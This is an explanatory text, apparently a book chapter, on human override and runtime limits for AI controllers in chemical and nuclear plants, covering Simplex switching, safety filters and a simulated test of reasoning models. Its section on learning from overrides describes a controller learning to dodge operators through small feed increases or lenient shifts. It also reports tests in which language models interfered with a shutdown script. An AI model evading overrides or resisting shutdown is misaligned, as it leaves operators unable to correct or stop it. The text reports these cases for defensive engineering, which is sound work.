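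K·e + I(old) − u(manual).

Bumpless transfer removes the jump by resetting the integral term at the moment of the switch:

I = u(manual) − K·e.

Putting this into the first equation gives u = u(manual), so the valve starts exactly where the operator left it.

Suppose that K is 5 percentage points per degree and Ti is 10 minutes. The tank has been running at its 80 °C setpoint with the valve 40 per cent open, so I is 40. The cooling water then warms up, and the operator takes manual control and opens the valve to 70 per cent. The tank is at 81 °C when the operator returns the loop to automatic. Without the correction, the controller calculates 5 × 1 + 40 = 45, and the valve closes by 25 percentage points within a second or so. The tank would have to warm by another five degrees before the proportional term alone restored that cooling. With the correction, I becomes 65 and the valve stays at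 70 per cent. It then opens by half a percentage point a minute while the tank stays one degree too warm.

Some controllers keep adding to the integral term while the loop is in manual. The output can then jump in either direction when the loop returns to automatic, and the jump gets larger the longer the loop has been in manual. Resetting the integral term prevents this too.

A bumpless switch can still bring the tank to the wrong temperature. Suppose the AI had lowered the setpoint to 76 °C before the operator took over. On the return to automatic, the tank is five degrees above its setpoint, I becomes 45, and the valve again starts at 70 per cent. The valve then opens by 2.5 percentage points a minute and steadily cools the tank, so unreacted feed builds up again. This is why the operator must confirm the setpoint, as listed in the table. Many controllers can also make the setpoint follow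 the measured temperature during manual control, so that the loop starts by holding the tank at its current temperature.

The same idea applies one level up, when an AI controller takes over a setpoint. Its first value should equal the current one, and its rate of change from there should be limited. Some learned controllers also store recent events. While suspended, these controllers should receive the operator's actual valve movements. Otherwise their first recommendation will be based partly on commands that never reached the plant.

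### Mode confusion

A smoother switch is easier to miss. Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the plant is in one mode but it is in another. During the drift, an operator might believe that the AI controller is still tracking the unreacted share twenty minutes after a monitor suspended the controller. If the AI is in supervisory mode but the operator thinks it is only advising, the operator may leave a bad recommendation on the screen to discuss with a colleague, unaware that the AI has already acted on it.

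In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in a different mode, in which nearly the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, several times too steep.

NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes nuclear plants where operators overrode a safety signal so that they could ventilate the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, during normal running. This unintentionally disabled the automatic closing of the ventilation valves. The operators did not know, and the control room had no continuous indication of it. At one company, this had happened intermittently since the start of May when staff found the problem in July during a review of procedures.

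Displays can help operators notice a switch between automatic and manual control. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. It starts from a NASA standard that treats notification of a mode change as a separate type of requirement from showing the automation's status. The distinction is useful in a control room because an operator who is looking elsewhere can miss a label that reads "AI suspended" and needs a sound or a message that stays until someone acknowledges it.

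Having fewer modes also helps. A seventh mode would raise the number of possible switches between modes from 30 to 42, and someone would have to specify, test and teach every switch that the design allowed. A mode such as "AI supervisory, feed only" should be added only if operators would act differently because of it.

### An override that does not depend on the AI

The mode switches are for normal operation. An override also has to work when the control system that carries out those switches has failed. Mavridou and colleagues make a similar distinction in their taxonomy. One category covers how people and machines share control from moment to moment, and another covers the authority to override, which designers build in from the start.

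The simplest override on the tank is a button wired into the circuit that holds the feed valve open. The current passes through two contacts in series, one in the protection system and one in the button. Opening either contact cuts the current, and the spring shuts the valve. A second circuit opens the emergency water in the same way. Neither circuit passes through the AI controller or its network, or needs the AI's power supply to reach the safe state. The AI can still signal the ordinary controls to increase the feed, but it can't close a contact that a person has opened.

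A stop button on the AI's own screen doesn't meet this standard, even if it satisfies a legal duty to provide a stop function, because it may freeze with the software it is supposed to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, warns that redundant components may also share software, communications, calibration or power. To find these less obvious shared parts, an engineer can follow the path from the operator's hand to the valve and check whether an AI fault could disable any part of it. The engineer should do the same for the readings the operator uses to decide whether to press the button. For this tank, a small panel with its own supply would be enough, with readings from the protection system's own temperature probe, a flow meter on the emergency water and switches that detect the actual valve positions.

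The override must also be fast enough. In the 12-minute runaway, the operator has one minute to spare, and a screen that requires a password and a confirmation first could easily use it up. One button that operates both valves would cut the two minutes of action to a few seconds and raise the margin to nearly three minutes. Diagnosis would still take four minutes, so the protection system is still necessary.

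Anyone should be allowed to press that button, including a fitter who sees a leak. Some presses will be mistakes, and each will lose a batch and require a restart, which carries its own risks. A hinged cover prevents accidental presses, but if a manager reprimands people for well-meant ones, they will soon stop using the button. In the hospital's boiler house, the same button might reduce output instead of stopping the plant completely.

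Technicians sometimes have reason to block the protection system, for instance to replace a temperature probe without tripping the plant. But the block removes the safeguard against a failure of the controls, and perhaps against a mistake by the AI. Anyone who wants to block it should need a second person's permission and should record the reason. The block should end automatically after a set time, and a display should show it while it is active.

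Without the time limit, one forgotten block a year could roughly double the rate of unchecked overheating. In the earlier illustrative figures, the protection system fails on one demand in a hundred and the reactor overheats unchecked once in a thousand years. If a technician blocks the trip once a year on a Friday evening and nobody removes the block until Tuesday morning, the protection system is unavailable for about another 88 hours, or one per cent of the year. Its probability of failure on demand rises to about two in a hundred, and the reactor overheats unchecked about once in 500 years. A two-hour limit would make the effect negligible. If the limit expires while the probe is still out, the plant may trip, so the display should warn the technician beforehand.

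### Three Mile Island and Forsmark

The rule therefore makes it easy to move the plant towards its safe state, but requires permission, a time limit and a record for blocking the protection system. Two events at nuclear plants that did not use AI provide a test of this rule, one in which operators made matters worse and one in which they improved them.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit but stuck open, so the circuit began to lose water. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, gives a preliminary timeline. About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, in which emergency pumps force water into the circuit. Operators stopped one pump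 by hand at about four and a half minutes and a second at about ten and a half. They restarted injection about a minute later but ran it only intermittently.

The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank whose cushion of steam controls the pressure in the circuit. The level was high even though the circuit was losing water, because steam took up space elsewhere. The NRC notes in a later summary that no instrument showed how much water covered the core, and that the staff reduced the emergency cooling to keep the pressuriser from filling completely. The core began to overheat after about an hour and three-quarters. Operators closed off the leaking relief valve about half an hour later, and roughly half of the core eventually melted.

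Stopping those pumps counts as blocking the protection system. Requiring permission would probably not have prevented it, since a supervisor with the same training, looking at the same level, would likely have agreed. A time limit on the block might have helped more. If the block had lapsed after 20 minutes and the pumps had restarted automatically, more than an hour would have remained before the core began to overheat, though the operators could have stopped the pumps again.

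The NRC tightened its wording on overrides within three days. On 11 April, *IE Bulletin No. 79-06* (1979) said that operators should not override automatic safety equipment "without careful review of plant conditions". On 14 April, *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) allowed an override only if letting the equipment run would make the plant unsafe. The later wording is better, but the crew at Three Mile Island might have thought they satisfied it, because a completely full pressuriser is a real hazard. Without the steam cushion, the pressure is hard to control.

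Numerical conditions leave less room for misjudgment. Bulletin 79-05A, which applied to reactors from the same manufacturer, set two alternative conditions for stopping injection. Either both low-pressure pumps had to be delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, with the plant stable for 20 minutes, or injection had to have run for 20 minutes with the coolant at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. The operators stopped the first pump after two and a half minutes of injection, which neither condition would have allowed. By minute six, some of the coolant was turning to steam.

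The permit to block a trip on the stirred tank should require instrument readings as well as signatures. If the AI controller flags the temperature probe as drifting, the operator should be allowed to block the trip only if a second probe disagrees with the first. The AI's diagnosis can't serve as the second reading if it is based on data from the same probe, and a supervisor's signature adds very little if the supervisor has only read the AI's explanation.

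The Forsmark event in Sweden began at 13.20 on 25 July 2006 with a short circuit in the switchyard that connects the plant to the grid. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), a voltage surge disabled two of the first reactor's four battery-backed power supplies. The reactor shut down and all four emergency diesel generators started, but two failed to connect because they needed control power from the disabled supplies. A separate fault blocked the alternative supply from outside the plant. The European Nuclear Society traces that fault to a protection device installed with its electrical phases in the wrong order.

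The same loss of power removed some control room readings. An event notice republished by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive, says that the staff had difficulty supervising the plant. After 22 minutes they manually reconnected outside power to the two sections that the missing diesels should have supplied. After about 45 minutes they confirmed that the shutdown was stable. The Swedish regulators' report, SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), says that core cooling was sufficient throughout.

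Restoring power moved the plant towards its safe state, so under the rule the operators would not have needed permission. They also acted in less than half an hour, the time British inspectors would want a design to manage without relying on operators. They did well with a control room partly out of action, but this is limited evidence for relying on people, because two of the four sets of safety equipment ran throughout. The plant's safety analysis had considered a loss of outside power combined with the failure of only one set.

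Forsmark also shows how an override can share a weakness with the system it overrides. The diesels and many of the readings the operators needed depended on the same battery-backed supplies. According to a message published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006), the Swedish regulator required the reactor's owner to secure the control-room displays against a loss of power and make the plant's gas turbine controllable from the control room before the reactor could restart. The owner, Forsmarks Kraftgrupp (2016), lists among its repairs a direct-current supply for the device that measures the diesels' speed. An override panel for an AI-controlled plant could easily have the same weakness if it ran from the same battery unit as the AI's computers.

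At both plants the operators had the authority to act but lacked enough information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists information, time and authority as requirements for effective intervention, and a rule about permissions provides only authority. The rule also assumes that people know which direction is safe. At Forsmark, reconnecting a supply that still had a short circuit on it could have caused more damage. Designers should therefore sort the likely actions into the two groups beforehand and set numerical conditions for any that an operator might misclassify, such as reducing emergency cooling.

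### Controllers that learn from being overridden

An override stops a bad action, but it may also change how the AI controller behaves later. Many learned controllers train on a simulator and then stay fixed. But if the owner lets the controller learn during operation, or retrains it on plant records, every override becomes part of its training data.

Reinforcement learning makes the effect easy to calculate. The software keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future score from taking action a in plant state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards a target. Two standard methods use different targets:

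Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken there, even if an operator chose it.

Suppose the tank's AI controller can keep the feed steady, which scores 8, or raise it. If it raises the feed, carrying on scores 10, but half the time the operator overrides the AI and cuts the feed, which scores 2. If we leave out the immediate reward and the discount, Q-learning gives raising the feed a value of 10, so the controller keeps raising it. Sarsa gives it a value of 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the controller stops raising it.

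With Sarsa, the controller has learned to avoid overrides, which is different from avoiding danger. Sarsa's answer may still look like the better one, since the operator presumably had a reason to cut the feed. But the controller could avoid overrides equally well by raising the feed without the operator noticing, for example in many small steps, or by raising it on the shift that overrides least.

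Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) set out to remove this incentive in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their model, an outside signal can sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with another. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still converges on the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. It then has no learned reason to avoid or seek interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions and that ordinary Sarsa does not, and gave a modified version of Sarsa that does.

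This property has a drawback, because the learner also ignores the operator's reason for intervening. In the example, Q-learning raises the feed again the next day, and the operator has to cut it again. If the higher feed is dangerous, an engineer has to penalize it in the reward or, better, set a hard limit on the feed. Someone therefore has to review each override and work out why the operator made it. The records must distinguish the operator's movements from the AI's, or the next round of training may attribute the operator's decisions to the AI. CISA and its partner agencies ask for logs that identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would help.

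The proofs also require conditions that a chemical plant can't fully provide. They concern the long run, after the agent has tried every action many times, which a reactor controller can't safely do. To allow this exploration, the theory lets the chance of an interruption taking effect approach certainty only gradually, whereas a plant override has to work the first time. Learning on a simulator avoids some of these problems if the simulator represents overrides realistically.

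El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2017 that when several learners share an environment, interrupting one can distort what the others learn, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. They solved this by having the learners detect interruptions and discard the experience gathered during them. The problem is relevant to installations with several controllers, like the one at Fadhili.

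Safe interruptibility is also of little help with large reasoning models, which can work out from a written description that someone may stop them, without having experienced it. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several language models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with a shutdown script to finish their tasks. In a few runs they did so despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The models were solving simple problems on a computer, and the tests don't show how often a model in a plant would do the same, but they give engineers a reason to keep the selector relay, the trip settings and the records of blocked trips on equipment that the AI controller cannot change.

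## Limiting what the AI can do to the plant

Nobody can list every mistake a large learned model might make, so designers limit the damage any mistake can do. They can restrict the AI controller's outputs to a fixed range, watch the AI for signs of trouble, switch to a simpler controller while it can still recover the plant, or correct the AI's actions one by one. These methods don't require designers to understand how the AI works, but each removes some of the freedom that makes the AI useful.

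### Bounded outputs

The simplest limit is a clamp. If the AI controller proposes a value u and the permitted range runs from a to b, the plant receives

max(a, min(b, u)).

Engineers often add a limit on how fast the value may change. A limit can also be physical, such as a stop that keeps a valve from opening far enough to exceed a certain flow.

If every permitted output is safe, nobody has to decide whether a particular output is correct. But it is harder to show that the outputs are also safe in combination. In the three-hour drift, 4 per cent of the tank's contents is normally unreacted at 80 °C. With the activation energy used earlier, and a reaction rate proportional to the amount of unreacted liquid, this share settles at about 5.5 per cent if the AI lowers the setpoint to 76 °C, and at the 7 per cent limit if it lowers it to 73 °C. A floor of 74 °C keeps the share below the limit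 at the normal feed, but if the AI may also raise the feed by 20 per cent, the share at 74 °C reaches 7.7 per cent. A floor of 76 °C is safe at both feed rates, but it also rules out settings between 74 and 76 °C that are safe at the normal feed.

Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as harmless. The owner still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment, and this is harder to show when the limits are tighter.

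Bounds also depend on accurate sensors. If the temperature probe reads four degrees high, a setpoint of 76 °C holds the tank at 72 °C. The unreacted share then rises to about 7.5 per cent without the AI exceeding any limit.

### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

A monitor that compares two probes would catch that fault. Adelard's report for ONR defines three types of monitor, shown here with possible checks for the tank.

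| Monitor | What it checks | Possible check on the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the AI's inputs and surroundings are within the range known to be safe | The two temperature probes agree | Unfamiliar combinations of readings are hard to define |
| Health | The AI's internal state, for signs of uncertainty | The proposed setpoint hardly moves when the readings change slightly | The check usually depends on the AI itself |
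| Behaviour | The AI's outputs | The proposed feed and temperature keep the unreacted share below 7 per cent | Limits tight enough to verify may leave the AI little to do |

Environment monitors are easiest to build for single readings, but checking each reading separately can miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, the training records might contain very cold cooling water in winter and a high feed rate in summer, but never both together. On the first cold day with a high feed rate, each reading would pass its range check even though the AI had never encountered the combination. Software can look for unfamiliar combinations, but it has to learn what is familiar from the same incomplete records. Adelard advises against relying heavily on this kind of detection. An owner could instead allow the AI to act only in conditions that engineers have tested, but this would sacrifice much of its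 ability to generalise. Sometimes it is easier to change the plant so that the condition is simple to check, for example by fitting a second probe.

Health monitors often use a confidence score from the AI. Adelard warns that this score is not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation. A model that is wrong about a drifting probe but reports high confidence would pass the monitor's check.

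The hard part of designing a behaviour monitor is deciding where to put the boundary. Adelard places the operating envelope inside both the region where hazard analysis shows the plant to be safe and the region where testing shows the AI to be effective. The edges of both regions are uncertain, and a learned model may perform well at two neighbouring test points but badly between them. A small envelope with simple edges is much easier to check than a large irregular one, but it may exclude the conditions in which the AI would have helped most.

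A monitor also needs a recovery plan for when it finds a problem. Adelard expects that the plan will usually be to hand over to a person, but the 12-minute runaway leaves no time for that.

### Switching while the plant is still recoverable

A backup that only has to keep the plant safe can be much simpler than the AI it takes over from. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is based on this idea. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process-control systems. The architecture combines an unverified controller, a verified fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Runtime assurance is the broader term for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify unsafe ones.

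The switching rule depends on which plant states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A plant can be within all its limits and still be unrecoverable, like a car a metre from a wall at full speed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the rule as a short procedure:

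1. Take the plant's current state and the AI's proposed action.
2. Predict the state that the action would produce one step later.
3. If that state is recoverable, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the fallback controller.

If the plant starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. The decision module accepts an AI action only if it leads to another recoverable state, and by definition the fallback controller also keeps the plant recoverable.

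For the tank, the simplest fallback controller shuts the feed. As before, this is enough only if the liquid left unreacted can't heat the vessel past 150 °C. With the same illustrative figures, the highest temperature the tank could reach without cooling is

M = T + 10x

where T is the present temperature in °C and x is the unreacted share in per cent. Process-safety engineers call M the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction.

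The reaction itself leaves M unchanged, because it lowers x and raises T by a matching amount. Only feed raises M and only cooling lowers it. If we ignore the small effects of cold feed and a rising liquid level,

rate of change of M = 10F − C

where F is the feed, in per cent of the tank's contents per minute, and C is the cooling, in °C per minute. Once the feed is shut, M can't rise. The tank is therefore recoverable whenever M is 150 °C or less.

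Suppose the tank is at 80 °C with 5.5 per cent unreacted, so M is 135 °C. The jacket cools the tank by a steady 2 °C per minute. The feed has no fixed cap, and the AI wrongly proposes a feed rate of 1 per cent per minute, five times what the cooling can balance. A decision module that checks once a minute predicts an M of 143 °C and accepts the proposal. A minute later it predicts 151 °C, so it rejects the proposal and shuts the feed.

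If the module returned control to the AI as soon as its next step looked safe, the feed would soon open for one minute in every five. This repeated switching, called chatter, wears out valves. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, which keeps the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. The tank's "AI suspended" mode is latched, because an operator has to record the cause before the tank can leave it.

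A simpler rule switches when the plant comes within a safety margin of the boundary, without predicting the effect of each action. The margin is the fastest possible rate of rise multiplied by the time between checks. If the cooling fails and the feed is at 1 per cent per minute, M rises by 10 °C per minute, so with one check a minute the switch has to happen at 140 °C. If the estimate of the unreacted share may also be one percentage point too low, the switch has to happen at 130 °C. Normal operation is at 120 °C, so the AI keeps only 10 of the original 30 degrees. Checking every six seconds would recover nine of the lost 20 degrees, and a better estimate of the unreacted share could recover up to ten more.

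Real plants have dozens of interacting variables, so engineers usually can't define the recoverable states with a simple formula. They can calculate a cautious subset in advance or have the decision module simulate the fallback controller from each predicted state. The simulated plant has to stay within the limits and end in a state known to be safe. Simulation takes less preparation than calculating the subset, but it needs a good model of the plant, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it looks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing the recoverable region as the main constraint on designing the switch.

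The guarantee applies only if the fallback controller and decision module work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash can stop them all. The decision module should therefore have its own hardware, and the plant still needs its separate protection system.

In return, engineers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety verification, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the AI. An AI that constantly triggers the fallback is useless even if the plant stays safe.

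Runtime assurance has already saved lives in aircraft, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Plant operators could likewise stop supporting a fallback controller that often cuts production unnecessarily.

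### Filtering one action at a time

An action filter reduces an unsafe command by just enough to make it acceptable. It chooses the permitted action closest to the AI's proposal, usually by minimising the squared difference between them. The most common rule for what is permitted uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

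where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but never by more than a fraction α of itself per minute, so in theory it never reaches zero.

For the tank, h is 150 − M. Its rate of change is C − 10F, so the condition becomes

F ≤ (C + αh)/10.

In the same state as before, M is 135 °C, h is 15 and cooling is 2 °C per minute. If α is 0.1 per minute, the largest permitted feed is (2 + 1.5)/10 = 0.35 per cent per minute. The AI proposes 1 per cent, so the tank receives 0.35. Ten minutes later, h has fallen to about 5.5 and the permitted feed to about 0.26 per cent. The feed eventually settles at 0.2 per cent, where it balances the cooling, with M just below 150 °C.

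The constant α sets how early the filter acts. At 0.02 per minute, the filter would have allowed only 0.23 per cent at the start. At 1 per minute, it would have let the AI's full 1 per cent through until M reached 142 °C. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes an industrial filter with one such setting, because filters built from precomputed safe sets typically intervene only at the edge of the set. The paper also offers a learned approximation for controllers that need faster results, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

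A filter restricts the AI less than a fixed cap does when the plant is well within its limits. At the normal M of 120 °C, the same filter with α at 0.1 would allow a feed of 0.5 per cent per minute, two and a half times the rate that balances the cooling. But engineers have to verify an equation and keep its inputs accurate, which is harder than checking that a valve has a mechanical stop. If dirt in the jacket makes the estimate of C too high, the filter allows too much feed.

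A filtered plant can also settle in a safe but undesirable state. Our tank comes to rest almost at its limit because the AI keeps proposing too much feed and the filter keeps cutting it back. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of obstacle avoidance. Many paths ended at the edge of an obstacle instead of at the target until the researchers optimised the controller and filter together. However, this ties the filter to one version of the AI, so engineers would have to check the filter again after retraining the AI.

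Specialists disagree about how smoothly filters work. Hobbs and colleagues expect them to avoid the abrupt changes of a Simplex switch, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists chatter among their drawbacks. Both may be right, because noisy readings and infrequent recalculation can make a filter's output jump even if the underlying equation is smooth.

A learned model can still be useful alongside a strict filter. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use one to rank the actions that a fixed safety check allows, but the model can never readmit an action the check has rejected. If no action passes, their system turns to a sequence of fallbacks: stop, back up, plan again, then ask a person. They also want developers to report how often each fallback occurs, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not much use.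 A plant owner should record every filter intervention for the same reason. A rising count may also be the first sign that the AI or a sensor is deteriorating.

### Limits in working installations

Google used several of these methods together in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that directly controlled the cooling of several data centres, having previously only made recommendations. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of actions, and sent the site the acceptable combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

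Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discarded low-confidence actions. The cloud software and the local control system each checked the remaining actions against their own limits. The system was monitored continuously, and any violation switched it automatically to a neutral state. The transfer was smooth to avoid sudden changes. The cloud and the site communicated constantly. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

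Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. By its own figures, savings measured against past performance rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. However, a data centre tolerates control errors better than a chemical reactor does. Conventional rules had run the cooling before the AI did, so Google had the kind of backup that Adelard doesn't expect most AI systems to have.

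The Yokkaichi column, which had no satisfactory automatic controller before the AI, is closer to Adelard's expectation. During development, the team retrained the model whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. According to Yokogawa, a revised model began operation in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Rule-based limits outside the model can stay in place when the model is revised. Control Global gives no numbers for the limits on the column's AI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the column's good record is due to the AI and how much to tight limits.

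### A reasoning model on a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed test of bounded AI authority in a chemical process uses language models. In the August 2026 preprint *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let large reasoning models respond to disturbances in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation derived from an industrial plant. Alhazmi, the sole author, works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC. He tested the models only in simulation and did not compare them with human operators.

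The simulated plant has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. It trips if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, the reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or one of three vessels becomes too full or too empty. Ordinary regulatory control ran throughout. The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times per run. It gave the model a summary of the readings and trends and let the model test actions on a simulator.

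The model could not move a valve. Each time, it had to give one diagnosis from a fixed list and choose one action:

- change one of nine setpoints within set limits;
- switch on one of two ready-made control functions, which correct the reactant mixture or cut production near a limit;
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25 per cent production cut;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

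Software then checked the action's range, size and timing. For setpoint changes and new control functions, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected any action that would cause a trip that would not otherwise happen, make a trip happen more than six minutes sooner, or reduce a pressure or temperature margin too far. After a rejection, the model had one chance to revise its proposal.

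Alhazmi tested each configuration in 13 scenarios. Five needed no intervention, five led to a trip under regulatory control alone, and three changed the required product composition beyond what regulatory control could follow. Each scenario ran with three patterns of measurement noise, making 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours per configuration. The engineered reference in the table is regulatory control with both ready-made functions permanently on.

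| Configuration | Runs kept within limits (of 39) | Runs with a correct diagnosis at some point | Proposals rejected by fixed limits | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control alone | 24 | – | – | – |
| Engineered reference | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 27 | $0.67 |
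| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 13 | $0.07 |

All four AI configurations clearly beat regulatory control alone. The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look, because 39 successes would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent even if the runs were fully independent. The scoring also counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, though no AI run ended in one. That rule suits a test of continued production better than a test of safety.

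Three of the 156 AI runs ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a reactant imbalance as a sticking valve, and a vessel overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model found the right cause in the same scenario and kept the plant running. In another run, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and drained a vessel. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly, then switched to a wrong diagnosis of lost feed and overfilled a vessel while responding to it.

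The model took at least one action in 42 of the 60 AI runs that needed no intervention. In 41 of those 42 runs, this did no serious harm. An operator would still have had more changes to follow, and a real plant might have lost some production or quality.

Every action that led to the trips had passed the checks. The checks tested one action at a time, but vessel levels depend on the combined effect of several actions over many hours. Suppose a vessel is 50 per cent full and an action makes it lose 3 percentage points an hour. The six-hour simulation ends at 32 per cent, so the action passes. Six hours later, another action raises the loss to 5 points an hour. The new simulation ends at 2 per cent, so that action passes too, but the vessel runs empty 24 minutes after the simulated period ends.

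The checking software could reject a new action but not undo earlier ones, and it compared each proposed action with a plant that the earlier ones had disturbed. Its simulator also did not include the true disturbance, so it could wrongly predict that an action was safe. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole sequence of actions as it develops. A Simplex rule would partly do this, because it tests whether the fallback can still recover the plant from its current state, regardless of how many actions led there. But it too would need a good enough model of the disturbance.

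Alhazmi also repeated the 39 high-effort Sonnet-5 runs without the six-hour simulation check, and again with no checks. All 39 runs stayed within limits both times. In the original runs, the simulation check had never rejected anything, and the three proposals that failed the fixed limits were at or barely beyond them. These results support his conclusion that the good decisions were the model's own, but they provide little evidence about whether the checks are worth having, since the checks had almost nothing to catch. He did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had 27 rejected proposals and two trips. Every version also kept the restricted list of actions, so the test doesn't show what a model with direct control of the valves would do.

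The experiment provides less evidence for the value of reasoning. A simple table of rules, using the same plant summary, actions and checks, kept the plant within limits as often as the best models, because switching on the ready-made functions was enough to deal with the dangerous disturbances. High-effort Sonnet-5 was better at diagnosis. In the 15 runs that tripped under regulatory control alone, it named the right cause at least once in every run, while the rule table did so in only two. A correct diagnosis could help a maintenance crew, but this score counts a run as correct even if the model gave wrong answers before or after the right one. The models' final diagnoses were less accurate.

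The test also left out faulty sensors and valves, as well as faults that no ready-made function could handle, so it is of little use to an operator trying to tell a drifting probe from a failing pump. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall takes a more cautious approach, in which language models only give advice and fixed safety logic checks it. That logic covers only the failure types its rules describe.

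The information given to the model also limited what it did. The original summary listed the required product composition beside the measured one but did not include the gap between them. When the required share fell from 54 to 40 per cent with no other disturbance, high-effort Sonnet-5 did nothing in all three runs. Once Alhazmi added the gap to the summary, the model corrected the composition every time.

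In the same 15 runs, high-effort Sonnet-5 cautiously ran the reactant feed about 19 per cent below the engineered reference, although the reference had also avoided every trip. The lower feed kept the average peak pressure to 2,774 kilopascals, compared with 2,797 for the reference. Alhazmi's instructions ranked safety above production and did not tell the model to restore output once the danger had passed.

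## Choosing how cautious the AI should be

An instruction to put safety before production doesn't specify how much production an AI controller should give up for how much safety. One such instruction left a reasoning model running the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant on a reduced feed. In the case of the stirred tank's unexplained four-degree rise, a very cautious AI shuts off the feed at once because the cooling pump might be failing. A more tolerant AI first checks the second probe and the water flow, and keeps the feed on if a drifting probe seems a much likelier explanation. The cautious AI rarely misses a failing pump but often stops the plant unnecessarily, whereas the tolerant AI loses fewer batches but will sooner or later dismiss a real pump failure as a false alarm.

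The choice between them depends largely on how probable a real hazard must be before the AI should shut the plant down.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the cost of a false shutdown and M the cost of a missed hazard. If the AI shuts down, the expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it keeps running, the expected loss is pM. Shutting down is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

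p > F/(F + M).

This applies a general principle from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), that any classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected loss, calculated from the probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same formula for yes-or-no decisions. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 80 per cent.

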